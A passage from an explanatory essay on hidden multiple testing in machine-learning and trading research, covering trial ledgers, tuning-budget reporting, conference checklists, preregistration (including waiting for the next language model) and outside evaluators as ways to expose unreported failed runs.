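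This kind of disclosure exposes abandoned versions of a strategy, but a researcher can evade it by leaving some out. There is also little sign that it has become common. *Backtesting and Validation*, an online course text, teaches López de Prado's template, but none of the 18 papers on trading agents that Xu and colleagues reviewed corrected for the number of configurations.

### A ledger with 1,620 trials

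A trial ledger is a dated record of every trial, including the failed ones. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) kept one for *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, which tested whether AI models that read company news can predict share prices. They recorded every filter, model, baseline and strategy they evaluated, starting with the first analysis. The ledger held 545 trials when they tested their planned strategies on data from January to July 2026.

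The best of 545 independent, worthless strategies should reach an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 over a test that short. Only one of the main planned strategies made money after trading costs. It traded on a handful of days, and its Sharpe ratio of 1.5 was far below 4.2. It would have failed even as the only trial, because its average return was only about 1.1 standard errors above zero.

Dehkordi and colleagues then explored the data further, which tripled the number of trials in the ledger to 1,620. The threshold rose by only about a tenth, to 4.6. An honest count that is somewhat too low therefore does little harm when there are already many trials.

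The record of failures was more informative than the count. One exploratory study looked for conditions under which the models' predictions worked best, such as a certain type of news. It checked 75 combinations of model and condition on two quarters of validation data, and eight passed. Trading strategies based on these eight had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the validation data, a result that a less careful team could have published. On the test data, the prediction changed sign for five of the eight, and every strategy lost money after costs.

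The ledger has weaknesses. Most of its entries are not trading strategies, so 545 is probably higher than the effective number of trials. Dehkordi and colleagues also kept the ledger themselves, and it couldn't include what they had learned before they started it, so readers depend on them to disclose that. They report that their AI research assistant had looked at two statistics from the test period before they designed the study, and that five of them had written an earlier paper on news and share prices with data that overlapped the test period.

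### Reporting the search

A team can also show how its best score depends on the amount of tuning. In 2019 Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Show Your Work*. The team tries B randomly chosen configurations and sorts their validation scores from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_B). The expected best score for a smaller budget of n trials is then

expected best of n = sum over i of vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ].

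The bracketed term is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. With five configurations and two draws, the probability that both draws fall below the top score is (4/5)², or 0.64, so the top score has a weight of 0.36.

Suppose the bird team tries five configurations of its new method and gets 70%, 74%, 78%, 80% and 84% on the validation set. Five configurations of the older method get 77%, 78%, 79%, 80% and 81%. The formula gives these expected best scores:

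| Tuning budget | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | 77.2% | 79.0% |
| 2 trials | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| 3 trials | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| 5 trials | 82.5% | 80.6% |

A paper that reported only the best scores, 84% and 81%, would hide that the new method is worse for anyone who can run only one trial. If the team had tuned its own method five times and run the older one once, the table would show that too, because the older method would have only one row.

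Raphael Tang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the formula's estimates are too low on average. The formula allows the same configuration to appear twice among the n draws, so it gives 82.5% for five trials of the new method even though the best of the five scored 84%. Drawing without repeats removes this bias. Both methods estimate validation scores, so the best configuration still needs to be checked on a test set.

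A team can evade this disclosure by manually finding a range of settings that all work well, then publishing a random search within that range. Its method will seem to need hardly any tuning. The formula also doesn't apply to searches that use earlier scores to choose the next configuration, since those trials aren't independent draws.

Most authors used to report much less than this. An appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research that uses machine learning, summarises a survey by Dodge and colleagues of 50 random papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of those papers, 74% gave at least some information about the best hyperparameters, but 10% or fewer gave details of the search.

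### Checklists

Many journals and conferences give authors a checklist of what to report. The REFORMS checklist by Kapoor and colleagues has 32 questions. The machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and AAAI have their own lists, which differ in what they ask about tuning and unreported runs:

| Checklist | Tuning | Runs outside the paper |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | The range of each hyperparameter, the reason for it and the method of choosing the best value, but only for models in the paper | A description of all models trained during the study, but not the number of runs |
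| NeurIPS (2025) | The hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | Whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed ones |
| AAAI | The number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter while developing the paper | No separate question |

The NeurIPS question about computing is the most useful for finding missing runs, if authors answer it with a number. Suppose the reported experiment took 40 hours on one graphics chip and the whole project took 4,000. The team could have run the experiment 100 times, and a reviewer can compare this with the break-even number. But a team can comply by writing that the project used more computing, without saying how much. Trials that take little computing, such as scoring a model's existing answers with another metric, are also hard to detect from computing time.

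The rules for completing these lists differ. According to López-Moreno and colleagues, AAAI considers the checklist in its final decision, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* rejects papers without review if the checklist is incomplete. The conference ICLR only encourages a statement on reproducibility. In 2026 the computer-vision conference CVPR introduced a form on which authors must describe their hardware but may choose whether to report how much computation they used. Kapoor and colleagues let authors leave a REFORMS item blank if they explain why.

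An editor can easily check that a checklist is complete, but not that its answers are true. Thomas and colleagues think checklists have had limited effect because they rely on authors to report on themselves. A study by Gabelica and colleagues, described in the same appendix to *REFORMS*, supports their doubt. It covered 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and in 1,669 cases (93%) they didn't. Opritoiu also found machine-learning papers whose checklists falsely promised a link to the code. Readers can discover a missing link or dataset by looking for it, but they can't check a claim about abandoned runs that way, so a false answer there carries less risk for the author.

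### Preregistration and registered reports

A preregistration is a dated public statement of hypotheses and planned analysis that researchers make before they know the results. It exposes later changes, such as switching to another metric, dropping a dataset or replacing a baseline. For a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, so the researchers have little reason to hide a failure.

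In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it.

Machine-learning researchers have little experience with either practice. Reviewers for workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 assessed proposals before their authors had run the experiments, but reviewers for the main conferences still mostly judge finished results. Dehkordi and colleagues describe preregistration as rare in empirical finance too.

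A practical difficulty is that the test data usually exist already. Anyone can download a public benchmark, try 100 configurations, and then preregister the winner. Dehkordi and colleagues faced this problem because they wrote their plan in October 2026, while their test period had ended in July. They took these precautions:

1. They put the 2026 prices behind a software lock.
2. They calculated a hash of the plan and the analysis code. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.
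3. The lock released the test results only if the hash still matched, and it recorded every access.
4. They could add later changes to a dated list but could not edit earlier entries.

The results suggest that the team didn't tune on the test period. For each day, the researchers measured how well their main model's predictions matched the ranking of the actual price moves, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The average fell from 0.065 on the last validation quarter to 0.020 on the test, and none of the five main hypotheses held up. But share prices are public, so readers still have to trust that nobody on the team looked them up elsewhere. A dishonest team could try its strategies on another copy of the data and then use the same lock and hash.

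Testing on future data solves this problem. Dehkordi and colleagues have also preregistered seven hypotheses for a period of at least three months that began in late October 2026, when almost none of the data existed. Many trading researchers could do the same, but they would have to wait for the data, and a few months is too short to confirm most strategies.

### Preregistering for the next language model

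When researchers use a language model to label data, they can wait for a new model instead of new data. Thomas and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Develop the prompt, settings and statistical analysis on current models.
2. Preregister them, together with an exact rule for which future models count.
3. Wait for the first model that fits the rule.
4. Run the preregistered analysis on it and report the result.

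A researcher may have found a prompt that produces the desired result on today's model, but cannot try it on a model that doesn't exist yet.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether 100 scientific reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The correct share was almost certainly zero, because chatbots were not yet widely available. In the other, the models compared what 100 people had eaten on two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The correct answer should have been the second day about half of the time. They used 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as hacked if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

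On the reviews, 17 of 23 successful hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diets. Thomas and colleagues had also preregistered their own experiment, and when the next eligible model came out, six of seven hacks failed.

These figures are weaker evidence for the diets than they seem. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so many of these "hacks" may have been luck. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations of model and prompt crossed the 53% threshold. After a successful hack, the same prompt crossed it on the next model only slightly more often, 27% of the time. Preregistration therefore removed nearly all the benefit of choosing a favourable prompt, but that benefit may have been little more than luck.

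The reviews are a better test of deliberate manipulation, and some of the effect carried over. A hacked prompt crossed the threshold again 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all combinations. The protection also weakened somewhat when Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who preregistered the most promising prompt, although at least 60% of the hacks still failed. The protection didn't seem to hide real effects. When they built a true difference into the diet data, the next model detected it about as often as a second measurement with the same model.

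A researcher who preregistered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next eligible model.

A researcher could preregister many prompts privately and publish only the one that worked. If each prompt had an independent 27% chance of working, ten preregistrations would give a 96% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues note that the AsPredicted registry blocks near-identical submissions and that the OSF registry makes every preregistration public after a delay. These rules would expose some of the failures, but only if readers searched the registries.

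The procedure also suits only studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. It doesn't help with a paper that introduces a new model and tests it on an old benchmark, because the authors already have both when they write the plan.

### Logs, time stamps and outside evaluators

A full log can show trials that a count or checklist leaves vague, such as extra seeds, discarded checkpoints and runs stopped early. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, logs helped an automated auditor find more than twice as many cases of selection by test score. But the rules that López-Moreno and colleagues describe mostly concern code, data and checklists. The log requirement that Hicsonmez and colleagues propose would not cover abandoned runs.

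Time stamps make it harder to alter a record later. A lab can send the hash of a file to an outside service, which confirms the date without seeing the contents. This proves that the file existed by then, but not that it was the lab's only one. A lab could time-stamp 100 secret plans and later reveal only the one that succeeded. The service would protect readers better if it published how many files each lab had submitted, although a lab could still use several accounts.

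Cryptographic methods can prove that a certain program produced a certain result, without revealing private data. Such a proof covers only the run that the lab chose to show, so it can't rule out other runs on another computer.

A lab can prove that its record of trials is complete only if an outsider controls something every trial needs. If only an outside evaluator has the correct answers to a hidden test set, the evaluator's records will include every test score. They will omit earlier validation runs, but those don't inflate the final score. A cloud company's bills could similarly show how much computing a lab bought, which would reveal large training runs but not small trials or work on the lab's own machines. If a test set is public and fits on a laptop, no outsider controls anything a trial needs, so there is no practical way to prove that the record is complete.

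An outside evaluator also has to publish its records and keep them available. The operators of Chatbot Arena could count the private models that each company submitted, but visitors to the site could not see them. López-Moreno and colleagues report that Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and benchmark results, disappeared in mid-2025, and that its historical results tables and many volunteer-added links are not fully recoverable. They therefore propose storing the results of outside checks with the journal or conference that published the paper. Under their proposal, a person who repeats an experiment would also have to report the range of hyperparameters and the rule for choosing seeds. This would document the new search, but not the original authors' failed one.

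### What honest disclosure costs

A researcher who reports every trial can lose a publication to one who doesn't. The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 described earlier passes the deflated test if the researcher reports 40 trials and fails if the researcher reports 100, so someone who ran 100 has a strong incentive to report only 40.

If only a few authors disclose their failed runs, reviewers may also mistake their honesty for a weakness. A paper that mentions 200 configurations looks less convincing than one that mentions none, even if the second team ran 2,000. A disclosure rule for everyone would reduce this disadvantage, though it would not stop people from lying. Reviewers would learn how many runs are normal and treat a missing number as a fault.

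Keeping records takes work too, particularly when several people run experiments on different machines. Software can do most of the logging, but somebody still has to explain what the runs were for. Companies also object that competitors can learn from a list of failed experiments what to avoid and what the company may try next. A trading firm that publishes its ledger could give away its strategies. It could instead let an auditor inspect the ledger and publish only the number of trials and a summary of their results, though readers would then have to trust the auditor.

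Rewards for disclosure have had mixed results. Some computing conferences award badges to papers whose code and data pass a check. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study that found these checks generally didn't bring papers more attention, although materials from papers with an availability badge were more likely to stay available for a long time. CVPR now offers awards for reporting how much computing was used. Registered reports give authors a stronger incentive, because a failed experiment no longer prevents publication.

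### Rewarding the people who check

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that the main conferences publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier papers, with the criticised authors involved in the review. They would put less effort into improving review before publication, because they doubt that reviewers, who are mostly unpaid and have a few weeks per paper, can find deep flaws among more than 27,000 submissions to a single conference.

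They argue that critics currently get little in return. One researcher found that a paper on a new optimizer had compared it with a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter, saying that the field would not value a publication about it. Another critique appeared in the online journal *Distill* and received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. The big conferences also have no editorial board that can withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance.

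In 2026, NeurIPS made a long-running reproducibility challenge one of its official tracks. Schaeffer and colleagues want a broader scope that includes reproducible but misleading results, such as a gain over a weak baseline.

A refutation can show that a gain disappears on fresh data or against a properly tuned baseline, which is often what readers most need to know, but it can't recover the missing runs. The prospect of a public refutation might also make authors more careful. But refutations come late. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples, a critical review of reinforcement learning covered papers up to six years old, which other researchers had already built on. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that some of their case rests on anecdotes and personal experience, and suggest a pilot to test whether the track would work.

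Critics can report selectively too. They might try 20 ways to reproduce a result and publish only the one that fails, so a refutation needs a trial ledger as much as the original paper does.
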